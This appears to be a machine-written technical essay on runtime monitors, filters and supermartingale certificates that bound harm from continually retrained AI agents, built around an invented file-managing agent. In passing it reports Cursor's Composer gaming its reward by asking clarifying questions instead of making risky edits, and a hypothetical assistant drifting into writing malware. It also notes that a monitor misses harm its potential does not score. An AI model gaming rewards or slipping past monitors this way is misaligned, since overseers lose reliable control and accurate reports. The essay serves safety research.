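# Runtime monitors based on Lyapunov-style potentials for learning agents

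## Potentials, monitors and agents that keep learning

A Lyapunov-style potential is a number computed from a system's state that is high when the system is close to harm and must not rise on average. If this condition holds, one can bound the harm the system does over a long run. A runtime monitor is a program that checks a system as it operates and raises an alarm when something looks wrong. A monitor for a potential tracks the number from step to step and looks for evidence that it is rising on average.

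Combining potentials with monitors is of interest mainly for agents that keep learning. An ordinary safety proof covers one *policy*, the rule by which an agent chooses its actions, and no longer applies once the policy changes. *Certified Continual Learning for Neural Network Regression* (Pham and Sun, 2024) explains that once developers retrain a verified neural network, nothing guarantees that the verified properties still hold. They probably do not if the new training overwrites old behaviour, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. The paper's method steers the retraining so that the proof still holds, and it preserved every verified property on four data sets. Those properties were narrow, however. One required an aircraft collision-avoidance network never to give a certain piece of advice in a certain range of situations. It is much harder to prove that an agent will do no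 damage during its next hundred thousand steps in surroundings that react to it, and few developers could repeat such a proof after every update. This raises the question of whether a condition on the run itself, on what the agent does and what follows, can replace a proof about its policy.

The question matters in practice because evaluators test a model before release and assume that users will get the same model afterwards. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), an essay by Fazl Barez, describes an imaginary coding assistant whose weights update whenever users accept or reject its suggestions. At release it refuses to write malware. Users push back on its refusals, often for legitimate reasons, and over thousands of conversations it learns to give way more easily, with no attacker involved. After six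 months, the evaluators' report no longer describes the model in use. Barez proposes, among other things, a limit on how far a deployed model may move from its tested state, but admits that the theory behind such limits is immature. He also says that frontier models do not yet learn continually at scale and may not for some time; Mint's *Who should be held liable for the harms of self-evolving AI?*, a newspaper column, likewise describes released models as having frozen weights. *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, a preprint by Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, including Barez, defines continual learning more broadly, to include memory that persists between sessions and even the build-up of text within one session, both of which are already in wide use.

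### A ball in a bowl

The Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov set out the underlying idea in his 1892 thesis on the stability of motion. Picture a ball rolling inside a bowl. To find its exact path one would have to solve the equations of motion. To show that it stays in the bowl, one needs only its energy. Friction drains energy and nothing puts it back, so if Φ(x) is the ball's energy in state x, then at every step t

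Φ(xₜ₊₁) ≤ Φ(xₜ).

Together, these inequalities imply that the energy at any later time is at most the energy at the start. If getting over the rim takes more energy than the ball started with, the ball never leaves the bowl. If a stricter inequality makes the energy fall whenever the ball is not at rest at the bottom, the ball also settles there.

Lyapunov realized that Φ can be any function that behaves like energy, so his method also applies to systems that have no physical energy.

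For a software agent the inequality is too strict, because chance affects what happens next. If the bowl is on a moving train, jolts sometimes throw the ball upwards, so its energy rises on some steps. The most we can require is that the energy does not rise *on average*. *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) describes functions of this kind as the probabilistic analogues of Lyapunov functions. Like Lyapunov functions, they are useful because they reduce a question about the whole future of a system to a check on a single step.

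### An agent that manages files

In an invented example, a company has a software agent that renames, moves, edits and deletes files on its shared drives, and its developers retrain the agent every 1,000 steps on feedback from users. They want to prevent unauthorised, irreversible deletions. The *harm signal* cₜ is 1 on a step with such a deletion and 0 on every other step. The potential Φₜ scores how close the agent is to such a deletion on a scale from 0 to 1. It is near 0 while the agent works on files that have a fresh backup and that it has no permission to delete, about 0.9 when the agent can delete files that have no backup, and 1 when such a deletion happens.

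Cursor, a maker of programming tools, updates its coding agent Composer on a similar schedule. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the company turns users' reactions into a training signal, adjusts the model's weights, runs its test suites and ships a new version as often as every five hours. Composer picked up some unwanted habits. At one point it learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because the reward carried no penalty for code it had not written. Cursor's staff caught the change through monitoring and altered the reward.

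The *state* xₜ of the file agent's world consists of the files, permissions, backups and pending requests at step t. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, define a policy as a map from each state to probabilities over the available actions. The *history* Hₜ is the full record up to step t, and it includes every retraining so far. The *conditional expectation* E[Φₜ₊₁ | Hₜ] is the average value that the potential would take next if one could rewind to step t many times and let the next step play out afresh. A *drift condition* puts a limit on that average:

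E[Φₜ₊₁ | Hₜ] ≤ Φₜ + b.

The *slack* b is a small expected rise that the condition allows at each step. When b is 0, the potential is a *supermartingale*, a random process whose expected next value, given the history, is never above its present value.

Suppose the file agent's potential is 0.3. With probability 0.9, the agent finishes an edit and the potential falls to 0.2. With probability 0.1, it gains deletion rights over a folder that has no backup, and the potential rises to 0.9. The conditional expectation is 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.27, which is below 0.3, so the condition holds without any slack despite the occasional large rise. Suppose the developers then retrain the agent, and its probability of gaining those rights from the same state increases to 0.3. The expectation becomes 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.41, and the condition fails unless the slack is at least 0.11.

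The inequality averages over the actions of whichever policy the agent is using at step t, rather than a fixed one, and the history includes the training that produced the current policy. The condition therefore still makes sense when the agent changes, whereas a proof about one version of the agent does not cover the next. This is the main reason to hope that the opening question has a positive answer.

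A monitor cannot observe a conditional expectation directly. It sees only one outcome at each step, and a jump from 0.3 to 0.9 can happen under the old policy as well as under the new one. As Giacobbe and colleagues stress, one increase is not yet a violation, so a monitor has to gather evidence over many steps. Even then, a clean record up to step 4,999 does not show what the agent will do after the retraining at step 5,000. Assurance about later steps requires a reason to believe that every policy the training might produce will satisfy the condition.

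The potential also needs to be *bounded*, meaning that it always lies between 0 and a fixed ceiling B (here B = 1). Without a ceiling, a very rare and very large jump can dominate the average change. For example, a potential might fall by 0.01 on almost every step and jump up by 20,000 once in a million steps. It would rise by about 0.01 a step on average, violating a zero-slack condition, yet nearly every record of 1,000 steps would show only a steady fall. A ceiling of 1 rules this out because no single step can then move the potential by more than 1.

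### Certificates, monitors and filters

A *certificate* is a potential together with a proof, or a statistical guarantee, that its drift condition holds. It offers the most of the three devices: a limit on harm that applies before the agent has taken a single step. It also rests on the most assumptions. *Neural Control and Certificate Repair via Runtime Monitoring* (2024), cited here as *Neural Control and Certificate Repair via Runtime Monitoring* (2024), is explicit that

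 a certificate function proves a property of the system under a given control policy, so a new policy needs a new proof. Changes in the surroundings can do the same damage. Giacobbe and colleagues give the example of a robot that starts 10 units from its target and at each step moves 0.01 forwards with probability 3/4 or slips 0.01 back with probability 1/4. Its distance to the target shrinks by 0.005 a step on average, which proves that it will arrive. Then they add a slope halfway along. In the steepest version the robot slips every time it reaches the midpoint, so it never gets past it, and the proof of arrival is worthless.

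Some methods can save part of a certificate after such a change. *VeRecycle* (2025) identifies which guarantees still hold when the dynamics change only in a known set of states, such as a wet patch of floor. *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair* (2026) patches the certificate around newly discovered unsafe regions, on average 17.3 times faster than retraining in the cases where retraining succeeds. Both methods depend on the change being confined to a limited region. Retraining an agent's neural network can change its behaviour in any state, so they are less useful to the file agent's developers.

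A *monitor* only watches and raises alarms. Giacobbe and colleagues define it as a pair of rules, one that fixes when to look next and one that decides whether to raise an alarm. They guarantee a low false-alarm rate α, meaning that if the drift condition holds throughout, the chance that the monitor ever raises an alarm is at most α. They do not guarantee how quickly it detects a real violation, but they measure this by experiment. Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*, add that an alarm is evidence against the drift condition, not a forecast that the system is about to become unsafe. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) notes, "Detection alone cannot prevent harm". When Cao and colleagues tied their monitors to a predefined intervention on a robot policy that acts on images and instructions, the number of unsafe runs fell, with an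 average of 0.43 milliseconds added to each step.

Pacchiardi and colleagues worry that monitors for learning systems may miss failures the agent learns later, because developers calibrate them on the version they release. A drift monitor avoids part of this problem, since it tests an inequality and does not compare the agent with an earlier version, but it still depends on a potential that somebody chose in advance. If Φ scores only deletion rights, and the retrained file agent learns that it can destroy a document by overwriting it with an empty one, the potential will stay low while the damage occurs.

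A *filter*, which some papers call a shield, blocks or replaces forbidden actions before they take effect. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) describes its usual parts: a check that scores the risk of the proposed action, a *fallback* policy with a safe alternative, and a mechanism that decides when the fallback takes over. Control engineers often call the check a monitor too, but it evaluates one action before the agent takes it, whereas a drift monitor evaluates a run as it unfolds. A filter is useful for learning agents because its guarantee need not depend on the policy behind it. *Value Functions for Temporal Logic* (2026) proves a result of this type, in which the filtered system meets its specification under any task policy. For the file agent, a filter could refuse every deletion of a file without a backup. Retraining would change what the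 agent attempts, but the filter would still apply the same rule. A *permitted policy* is any policy whose executed actions all pass the filter, however the agent learned it.

According to *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026), that guarantee holds only if the system starts in a state from which the fallback can keep it safe and the filter rejects every action that fails the check. The check and the fallback also both depend on correct information. *Physical AI* warns that a shared sensing fault can disable both at once, and a backup index that is a day out of date would do the same in the file agent.

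### What "safe in the long run" can mean

People use the phrase for at least three different properties, and a potential that secures one of them may do nothing for another.

The most common safety requirement in the research literature is low average harm per step. Wachi and colleagues list a limit on the expected total of a harm signal between 0 and 1 as one of the most popular formulations. Dividing that total by the number of steps gives the average, which a bounded potential can limit if the drift condition also includes a term for harm. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a limit on an expectation does not guarantee that every individual run stays within it, and some runs may go much worse.

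A small chance of *ever* reaching an unsafe state is a more demanding property over long periods. Suppose the file agent makes an irreversible deletion on one step in 10,000, independently each time. Its average harm is 0.0001, which sounds excellent. Over 100,000 steps, though, one should expect ten deletions, and the chance of getting through without any is about 1 in 22,000. For harm that is either 0 or 1 on each step, the two measures obey a simple pair of inequalities over T steps:

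average harm ≤ chance of any harm ≤ T × average harm.

The left-hand inequality holds because a run without harm adds nothing to the average and a harmful run adds at most 1. The right-hand inequality, which Wachi and colleagues also use, holds because the chance that something happens at least once cannot exceed the expected number of times it happens. When T is in the hundreds of thousands, the gap between the two sides is very large.

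*Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the right-hand inequality to turn a limit on expected harm into a limit on the chance of harm. For 1,000 steps and a permitted chance of 1%, its method adds 0.99999 to a running total for each unsafe state and subtracts 0.00001 for each safe one. If the expected total is at most zero, and later steps count as much as early ones, then the expected number of unsafe states is at most 0.01, and so the chance of meeting any is at most 1%. Limiting the chance to 1% does not limit the expected number in the same way. An agent that becomes unsafe in 1% of runs, and then stays unsafe for 500 steps, meets the 1% limit, but its expected number of unsafe states is 5.

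Recovery, meaning return to safe states after a disturbance, is the property closest to what Lyapunov studied. Suppose an administrator gives the file agent deletion rights over the wrong folder and its potential jumps to 0.8. Recovery concerns whether the potential comes down again, and how soon. The supermartingale condition doesn't guarantee that it will, since a potential that stays at 0.8 forever also satisfies that condition. Recovery calls for a stronger condition, under which the potential falls by at least some fixed amount on average whenever it is high. The robot on flat ground satisfies one. It has 9 units to cover before it stops at distance 1 from its target, at 0.005 a step, so it needs 1,800 steps on average. But recovery is of little use where the harm is permanent, since an agent could promptly bring its potential back to 0.1 after every such mistake and still have deleted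 a file each time.

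## Bounding average harm with a bounded potential

The drift condition for the file agent limits how fast the potential may rise, but it has no term for harm. To bound average harm, we add one:

E[Φₜ₊₁ + cₜ | Hₜ] ≤ Φₜ + b.

The harm cₜ is still unknown when step t begins, so the condition averages over it too. The expected next potential may be at most the present potential, minus the expected harm, plus b. The potential always stays between 0 and B, and if the expected harm in a step exceeds b, the potential must fall in expectation by at least the excess.

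Suppose the file agent has gained deletion rights over a folder that has no backup, so its potential is 0.9. On the next step, it deletes a file with probability 0.02, which raises the potential to 1. With probability 0.28, an administrator revokes the rights and the potential falls to 0.2. Otherwise the potential stays at 0.9. The expected next potential is 0.02 × 1 + 0.28 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.706, and the expected harm is 0.02. Their sum is 0.726, which is below 0.9, so the condition holds without needing any slack. If no administrator ever revokes the rights, the sum is 0.922 and the condition needs a slack of at least 0.022.

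### Adding up the steps

Suppose the condition holds at every step from 0 to T − 1. Averaging both sides over all the histories that could have led to step t gives

E[Φₜ₊₁] + E[cₜ] ≤ E[Φₜ] + b.

There is one such inequality for each step, and we add them all together. E[Φ₁] is on the left of the first inequality and on the right of the second, so it cancels. The same happens to every potential between the first and the last, which is why mathematicians call this a telescoping sum. What remains is

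E[Φ_T] + E[c₀ + c₁ + … + c_{T−1}] ≤ E[Φ₀] + bT.

The final potential Φ_T is at least 0, so we can drop it, and the initial potential Φ₀ is at most B. The expected total harm is therefore at most B + bT. Dividing by T gives the central result:

average expected harm per step ≤ b + B/T.

The agent's policy affects the conditional expectation, but the proof uses only the fact that this expectation satisfies the inequality. The proof therefore allows the agent to use a different policy at every step, even if its developers choose each one based on everything that has happened so far. The environment's behavior can also change over time. However, the proof assumes that the inequality holds under each policy the agent actually uses, which is the hard part to establish.

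With B = 1 and b = 0.001, the bound works out as follows.

| Steps | Harms allowed by the slack | Harms allowed by the initial potential | Bound on expected harms | Bound per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 1 | 1.1 | 0.011 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.002 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 1 | 11 | 0.0011 |
| 100,000 | 100 | 1 | 101 | 0.00101 |

The bound per step is ten times as high over 100 steps as over 10,000, because the initial potential allows one extra harm, which is averaged over fewer steps. The 100-step bound is nearly tight. An agent could start at potential 1, cause a harm on its first step, drop to potential 0 and then cause harm with probability 0.001 on each later step. It would satisfy the condition throughout, with 1.099 expected harms in 100 steps. If the developers know that the agent starts at 0.1, they can replace B with 0.1, which lowers the bound for 100 steps to 0.2 expected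 harms.

In the long run, only the slack b affects the bound on average harm. If an agent keeps causing harm at a rate of 0.001 per step, no bounded potential can satisfy the condition with a slack below 0.001. With b = 0, the expected harm over the agent's entire future is at most B, a stronger guarantee than most developers could hope to prove.

The slack may also vary, and its average then replaces b. Suppose one bad retraining raises the necessary slack from 0.001 to 0.05, and the developers undo it after 100 steps. Over 10,000 steps the bound becomes 9.9 + 5 + 1 = 15.9 expected harms instead of 11. So a short lapse raises the bound by a limited amount, provided the potential keeps the same definition and does not jump when the agent changes.

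### What the ceiling adds

The proof used the ceiling only once, to limit the initial potential. A potential without a ceiling would also give a bound on average harm, namely b + E[Φ₀]/T. But the ceiling makes the bound hold from any point in the run. For any step s and any history up to it,

E[cₛ + … + cₛ₊T₋₁ | Hₛ] ≤ Φₛ + bT ≤ B + bT.

Without the ceiling, a long period without harm could allow a disastrous amount of harm later. With a slack of 0.001, the potential could rise by 0.001 per step over a million harmless steps and reach 1,000. The agent could then cause hundreds of harms in quick succession without violating the condition. With a ceiling of 1, the expected harm over the next 100 steps is at most 1.1, regardless of the agent's earlier behavior.

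The ceiling also limits how long the agent takes to recover. Choose a *safe set* of states, and suppose that the potential falls by at least e per step on average whenever the agent is outside it. Let τ be the number of steps until the agent is back in the safe set. Treat each step outside as a "harm" of size e and stop counting on return. The same sum then gives e × E[τ] ≤ Φ₀, and so

E[τ] ≤ Φ₀/e ≤ B/e.

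Suppose the file agent's safe set is all states with a potential of 0.2 or less, and that outside it the potential falls by 0.02 a step on average. If an administrator's mistake raises the potential to 0.8, the agent needs at most 40 steps on average to return to the safe set, and at most 50 from the worst possible state.

This is a numerical form of Foster's theorem. *On the Stochastic Matrices Associated with Certain Queuing Processes* (Foster, 1953) gave criteria for classifying *Markov chains*, random processes whose next state depends only on the present one, by whether and how quickly they return to states they have left, and applied them to queues. In its usual form, the theorem concerns a chain that can get from any state to any other. If some non-negative function of the state falls by at least a fixed amount on average at each step from outside a finite set, and its expected next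 value is finite from inside that set, then the chain returns to every state in finite expected time.

*Stability of Markovian Processes I* (Meyn and Tweedie, 1992) derives bounds like the one above from a general identity for sums that stop at a random time. If the chain starts inside the set, the bound on its first return time includes an extra step, because the first move may take it out. The potential may depend on the chain's whole history, not only its present state, which matters for a learning agent because that history includes its training.

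Even a very crude potential can work. Tudor (2025), in *A Transience Criterion For Uniformly Bounded Markov Chains*, describes a chain on the whole numbers that jumps from any state i above 0 to either 0 or 3i, each with probability 1/2. Its position rises by i/2 on average, so position does not work as a potential. But a potential equal to 0 at state 0 and 1 everywhere else falls by 1/2 on average, which proves that the chain returns to 0 within two steps on average from any state. Likewise, if the file agent had at least a 2% chance on every step of a restart into a safe configuration, its expected return time would be at most 50 steps, whatever else it did.

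If a bound on the expected return time holds from every state, very long absences are rare. Suppose the expected return time is never more than 50 steps. Then the chance that the agent stays away for 100 steps is at most one half. If it does stay away, the same bound applies to each further 100 steps, so the chance of an absence of 1,000 steps is at most 1 in 1,024. *Yet Another Quantitative Harris Theorem* (2023) quotes a sharper result from Meyn and Tweedie's textbook for potentials that shrink by a fixed proportion outside a set. In the paper's version, the limit on long absences is proportional to the potential at the start, so a ceiling on the potential gives one limit for all starting states.

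For Markov chains, bounded potentials lead to a stronger conclusion, *uniform ergodicity*. Meyn and Tweedie (2012), in *V-Uniform ergodicity*, describe it as convergence to long-run behaviour with a bound that does not depend on the starting point. *A note on the uniform ergodicity of diffusion processes* (2025) proves it for a class of continuous-time processes using a bounded Lyapunov function and a *petite set*, a set of states that all share some minimum probability of the same later outcomes. In a worked case from *Uniform convergence of conditional distributions for one-dimensional diffusion processes* (2022), the distance from long-run behaviour after time t is at most a constant times L(x)e^(−γt), where L(x) is the Lyapunov function at the starting point x. Since L never exceeds some number M, replacing L(x) with M gives the same exponential bound for every starting point.

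This last result may not hold for an agent that developers keep retraining. Uniform ergodicity requires a fixed rule for moving from one state to the next, and such an agent may have no settled long-run behaviour to converge to. The bounds on average harm and return time still hold because they depend only on the inequality.

### When a potential merely does not rise

A potential that never rises on average does not guarantee that a system will recover, and a bounded one can even be used to prove that the system may never return.

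Suppose a walk on the whole numbers moves up one with probability 2/3 and down one with probability 1/3, with home at 0. The function 2^(−i) lies between 0 and 1 for every position i. At position 3 it equals 1/8, and its expected next value is also 2/3 × 1/16 + 1/3 × 1/4 = 1/8. The expected next value equals the present value at every other position above 0 too. The walk therefore isn't certain to get home from position 3, because the function equals 1 at home, and a function that starts at 1/8 and never rises on average can't be certain to reach 1. The walk gets home from position 3 with probability 1/8 and otherwise drifts away forever.

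Tudor's general criterion is that a chain is *transient* if some bounded function does not rise on average outside a finite set and is lower at some state outside the set than at every state inside. A transient chain has a positive chance of never returning to a state it has left. He also gives a theorem for proving that a chain always returns. It too uses a function that does not rise on average outside a finite set, but the function must grow without limit far from the set, which a bounded potential cannot do. Tudor also shows that some chains with jumps of limited size are transient even though their average outward movement shrinks towards zero with distance.

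An agent that never returns to the safe set may not recover, but never returning is good when the set consists of unsafe states. In that case, the same argument gives an upper bound on the chance that the agent ever reaches them.

### Controlling queues

Engineers have long used the telescoping argument to run communication networks. Packets arrive at random and wait in queues, and in each time slot a controller decides which to send and how much power to use. It has to keep the queues from growing without limit while holding down average power. The *drift-plus-penalty method* does both with one potential.

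The method takes L, a weighted sum of the squares of the queue lengths, as a measure of congestion. In each slot the controller looks at the queues and picks the action that minimises a bound on

(expected rise in L) + V × (expected penalty),

where the penalty is, for instance, the power used, and V is a weight that the engineer chooses. Typically the controller does not need to know the traffic rates or the probabilities of good and bad reception. Neely (2010), in *Queue Stability and Probability 1 Convergence via Lyapunov Optimization*, gives conditions under which this choice leads to bounds on both averages. If we write c for the penalty, c* for its target and b for the constant in his condition, the part that concerns the penalty becomes

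E[Lₜ₊₁ | Hₜ] − Lₜ + V × E[cₜ | Hₜ] ≤ b + Vc*.

Dividing this inequality by V gives the harm condition with potential L/V and slack c* + b/V. Neely's three-line proof uses the same telescoping sum and also conditions on the full history. It bounds the average penalty over T slots by c* + b/V plus a term that depends on the initial queues and shrinks as T grows.

A larger V brings the penalty closer to its target, but Neely's bound on the average backlog grows linearly with V. Suppose the target is 2 watts, b is 50, and each queued packet lowers the right-hand side of the condition by 1. For V = 100, the long-run bounds are 2.5 watts and 250 packets. For V = 1,000, they are 2.05 watts and 2,050 packets. *Low Power Dynamic Scheduling for Computing Systems* (2011) finds the same trade-off when a processor schedules computing tasks, and adds that with longer queues the system also takes longer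 to meet its other average limits. *A Simple Convergence Time Analysis of Drift-Plus-Penalty for Stochastic Optimization* (2014) shows that reaching an accuracy of ε takes on the order of 1/ε² slots, so ten times the accuracy can take a hundred times as long. With a fixed ceiling B, by contrast, the term B/T falls below ε after B/ε steps.

*A neural drift-plus-penalty algorithm for network power allocation and routing* (2025) extended the method with a flexible function of the backlog. A larger constant in its drift bound allows more freedom in choosing this function but loosens the guarantees on both queues and penalty. Slack in a learning agent's drift condition would involve the same tradeoff.

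The argument works in practice in queueing control, but the controller there has an advantage that a monitor lacks. It takes the potential into account when choosing every action, so its choices ensure that the drift condition holds. The file agent chooses actions to please its users, so its developers have to ensure the drift condition in another way, such as with a filter or a restriction on training.

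### Limits of an average

A bound of 0.0011 harms per step still allows a catastrophe, such as the loss of the company's only archive. Developers can give the archive more weight, for example by counting its loss as 1,000 harms. With B = 1 and b = 0.001, the condition then limits the chance of losing it on any one step to about 1 in 1,000, since expected harm on a step cannot exceed Φₜ + b. But a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing the archive still has the same expected harm as the certain loss of one ordinary file, and the company may not consider the two equally bad.

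A particular run can have far more than 11 harms in 10,000 steps, even if the expected number is at most 11. Without further information, one can say little more than that the chance of 220 or more harms is at most 11/220, or 5%. Longer runs are more predictable. Neely proves that, if sudden changes in the queues are not too extreme, his long-run bounds hold with probability 1 for the averages in the actual run, as well as for their expectations. A bounded potential with a 0-or-1 harm signal rules out extreme changes. For a million steps, the expected total is at most 1,001 harms, and the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality, a standard result on sums of bounded random changes, implies that the actual total is below about 3,450 with 95% probability.

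The most serious limit is that the inequality has to hold for the real system. Developers usually check a drift condition in a simulator or a learned model, whose errors act as extra slack. Suppose the model puts 1% of the probability on the wrong outcomes at each step. Since Φ + c always lies between 0 and 2 here, its expected value could be wrong by up to 0.02. The true slack could then be 0.021 instead of 0.001, which would raise the bound for 10,000 steps from 11 expected harms to 211. Without a ceiling on the potential, even a 1% error could make the true slack arbitrarily large. Running the agent longer does not help, because the error adds to b and only B/T shrinks with time. The harm signal must also be accurate, because the bound covers only the deletions that the signal records.

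## Bounding the chance of ever reaching an unsafe state

If the file agent could destroy the company's only archive, the company would care less about average harm than about the chance of that ever happening. A potential can limit this chance too, and the drift condition no longer needs a term for harm. Suppose Φ is never negative, is at least L in every *unsafe state* (here, every state in which the archive is gone), and is a supermartingale, meaning that it meets the drift condition with zero slack. Then

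chance of ever reaching an unsafe state ≤ Φ₀/L.

With Φ₀ = 0.02 and L = 1, the chance of ever reaching an unsafe state is at most 2%. This bound applies however long the agent runs and however often its developers retrain it, provided the condition holds under every policy it uses.

### Ville's inequality

The French mathematician Jean Ville proved this in 1939. *Randomized and Exchangeable Improvements of Markov's, Chebyshev's and Chernoff's Inequalities* (2023) describes his result as strictly stronger than Markov's inequality. By Markov's inequality, a non-negative quantity with an average of 0.02 is 1 or more with probability at most 0.02, because a higher probability would raise the average above 0.02.

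A supermartingale that starts at 0.02 has an average of at most 0.02 at step 500, so Markov's inequality limits the chance that it is 1 or more at that step to 2%. This is enough for a permanent loss, such as that of the archive, but not for an unsafe state that the agent can leave, such as one in which confidential files are briefly public, because the potential may have reached 1 at step 300 and fallen by step 500. Adding up the 2% limits for all 500 steps would cover such runs, but the total would be 1,000%, which is useless as a limit on a probability.

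Ville's inequality avoids the sum by stopping the process at its first crossing:

1. Record Φ at every step. The first time it reaches L or more, freeze the record at that value for good. Call the recorded value Z.
2. Z is also a supermartingale, because it equals Φ before the freeze and does not change afterwards.
3. The average of Z at step N is therefore at most Φ₀.
4. In every run that has reached L by step N, Z is at least L. In every other run it is at least 0. The average of Z is therefore at least L times the chance of having reached L by step N.
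5. Putting steps 3 and 4 together, that chance is at most Φ₀/L. This limit does not depend on N, so it also holds for the chance of *ever* reaching L.

*SCARCE* (2026) gives the same proof and makes the limit in step 5 rigorous. *Bits per Spike as a Betting Game* (2026), a paper on neural data, explains the result by imagining a huge number of simulated games, each infinitely long. If the file agent's developers could simulate a million endless runs, they should expect at most 20,000 runs in which the potential ever reaches 1.

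Without more information, Φ₀/L is the tightest possible bound. For example, a gambler who starts with $2 and bets $1 at a time on a fair coin until he has either $100 or nothing reaches $100 with probability exactly 2%. The bound depends on the floor at zero, since with unlimited credit he would be certain to reach $100 eventually. *A Generalisation of Ville's Inequality to Monotonic Lower Bounds and Thresholds* (2025) gives the exact limit for intermediate cases. With $98 of credit, his chance is 100/198, or about 51%.

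By contrast, we can always impose a ceiling on the potential. If it sometimes exceeds L, we can replace those values with L, and it will still not rise on average. The smallest valid potential already has a ceiling. With L = 1, it is the true chance of ever reaching an unsafe state from the present position, which lies between 0 and 1. Every other valid potential overestimates this chance.

The current value of the potential therefore also bounds the chance of failure from that point on. If the potential has risen to 0.3, that chance is at most 30%. This is consistent with the 2% bound at the start, because the potential reaches 0.3 in at most 0.02/0.3, or 6.7%, of runs.

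Requiring zero slack is very restrictive for an agent that does routine work. Suppose the potential drops to 0.1 whenever the file agent gives up its deletion rights and rises to 0.3 whenever it gets them back. With zero slack, Ville's inequality implies that each such rise has a chance of at most one third, whatever happened before, so the chance of ten rises is at most 1 in 59,049. An agent that gains and gives up the same rights every morning therefore cannot satisfy the condition with this potential. Its developers would have to either accept some slack or assign a lower potential to holding the rights, which they could justify only if misuse were very unlikely.

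### Barrier certificates and slack

In the 1960s, Harold Kushner developed a theory of stability for random systems that uses supermartingales as Lyapunov functions. In 2007, Prajna, Jadbabaie and Pappas applied supermartingales to safety checks, using what they called *barrier certificates*. A barrier certificate for a random system is a non-negative function that is low wherever the system may start, high in every unsafe state, and does not rise on average. *k-Inductive and Interpolation-Inspired Barrier Certificates for Stochastic Dynamical Systems* (2025) credits Prajna, Jadbabaie and Pappas with the theorem that such a function limits the chance of reaching an unsafe state.

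Without randomness, the system behaves like the earlier ball in the bowl and never crosses the rim to the unsafe states beyond it. Randomness can carry some runs over the rim, and the certificate puts an upper limit on the probability of this. Engineers like the method because they don't have to compute the exact chance of failure, which quickly becomes impractical for large systems. *On the Construction of Barrier Certificate* (2025) shows that the certificate gives an upper limit on the probability that an exact step-by-step calculation would produce.

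Few physical systems satisfy the condition with zero slack, which requires that the potential never rise on average. A potential at 0 cannot fall, so under this condition it must stay at 0 forever. A drone hovering in gusty wind can't meet this requirement, because a gust could move it somewhere worse from any position. As *A Barrier Function Approach to Finite-Time Stochastic System Verification and Control* (2019) explains, Steinhardt and Tedrake's *Finite-Time Regional Verification of Stochastic Non-Linear Systems* (2012) lets the potential rise on average at up to a constant rate, but its guarantee covers only a limited period.

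The proof needs only one change. Until the freeze, the average of Z may now rise by b per step, so after N steps it is at most Φ₀ + bN. Hence

chance of reaching an unsafe state within N steps ≤ (Φ₀ + bN)/L.

With Φ₀ = 0.02, L = 1 and b = 0.000001, the bound for 10,000 steps is 0.02 + 0.01, or 3%. The harm condition of the previous section gives the same bound, because the chance of any harm is at most the expected number of harms. But that condition must hold for all N steps, while the one used here only has to hold until the first failure.

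Jagtap, Soudjani and Zamani prove this bound for L = 1 in *Temporal Logic Verification of Stochastic Systems Using Barrier Certificates* (2018). To get the tightest bound, they search by computer for a function that minimises the starting value and the slack. They then combine several certificates to check more complicated requirements, such as the order in which a system may visit certain regions. Retraining the agent makes this harder because one function has to serve every policy. For systems that switch between modes, *Verification of Switched Stochastic Systems via Barrier Certificates* (2021) notes that a shared function may not exist or may give loose bounds.

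The limit grows in a straight line and becomes useless after 980,000 steps, when it reaches 100%. One can do better if the permitted rise depends on the state. For L = B = 1, suppose that

E[Φₜ₊₁ | Hₜ] ≤ Φₜ + b(1 − Φₜ).

The potential may now rise by up to b on average when it is at 0, and by less as it approaches 1. The inequality means that the safety margin, 1 − Φ, keeps on average at least a fraction 1 − b of its value at each step. If we again freeze the record at the first failure, where the margin is 0, the average margin after N steps is at least (1 − b)ᴺ(1 − Φ₀). The margin is never more than 1, and it is 0 in every run that has failed, so the chance of getting through N steps without failure is at least this average.

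| Steps | Limit with constant slack b | Limit with slack b(1 − Φ) |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3% | 2.98% |
| 100,000 | 12% | 11.3% |
| 1,000,000 | none | 64% |

*Verification and Control for Finite-Time Safety of Stochastic Systems via Barrier Functions* (2019) uses a state-dependent condition that includes constant slack as a special case. Its bounds are never worse than those from constant slack, and are often better for very noisy systems. For the file agent, the difference is negligible over 10,000 steps. It matters more over a million steps, but a 64% risk to the archive would be too high for most companies.

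### When no permanent guarantee is possible

Suppose that on every step, whatever has happened so far, the agent's chance of losing the archive is at least p. The chance that the archive survives N steps is then at most (1 − p)ᴺ, which tends to 0 as N grows. If p is one in a million, the chance of losing the archive is at least about 1% over 10,000 steps and 63% over a million. Over a billion steps, its chance of surviving is at most about 1 in 10⁴³⁴.

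A different potential would not help. The true chance of eventual failure is 1 from every state, and a valid zero-slack potential cannot give a bound below the true chance. Φ₀ must therefore be at least L, so the bound is 100%.

A permanent guarantee is possible only if the risk per step shrinks towards zero fast enough. If the slack varies from step to step, the total slack replaces bN in the bound. Suppose the slack is 0.005 on the first step and halves on each later one. The total never exceeds 0.01, so the chance of ever failing is at most 3%. If instead the chance of failing on step t, given no earlier failure, is 0.001/t, the risk still shrinks towards zero, but too slowly. These chances add up to only about 0.014 over the first million steps, but their sum grows without limit, so failure is eventually certain.

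Developers can stop the risk from accumulating by switching the agent off after a fixed period or permanently removing its access to the archive. If they want it to keep working with the archive, some risk will remain on every step, if only from faulty hardware, so it is sensible to choose a period and limit the chance of failure within it. Long periods need extremely small slack. To stay below 3% over a billion steps, starting from 0.02, the slack can be at most 0.00000000001 per step. Testing alone could hardly establish a failure rate this low, because by a common rule of thumb it would take about 300 billion independent trials without a failure to do so with 95% confidence.

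### The 2013 exchange on self-modifying AI

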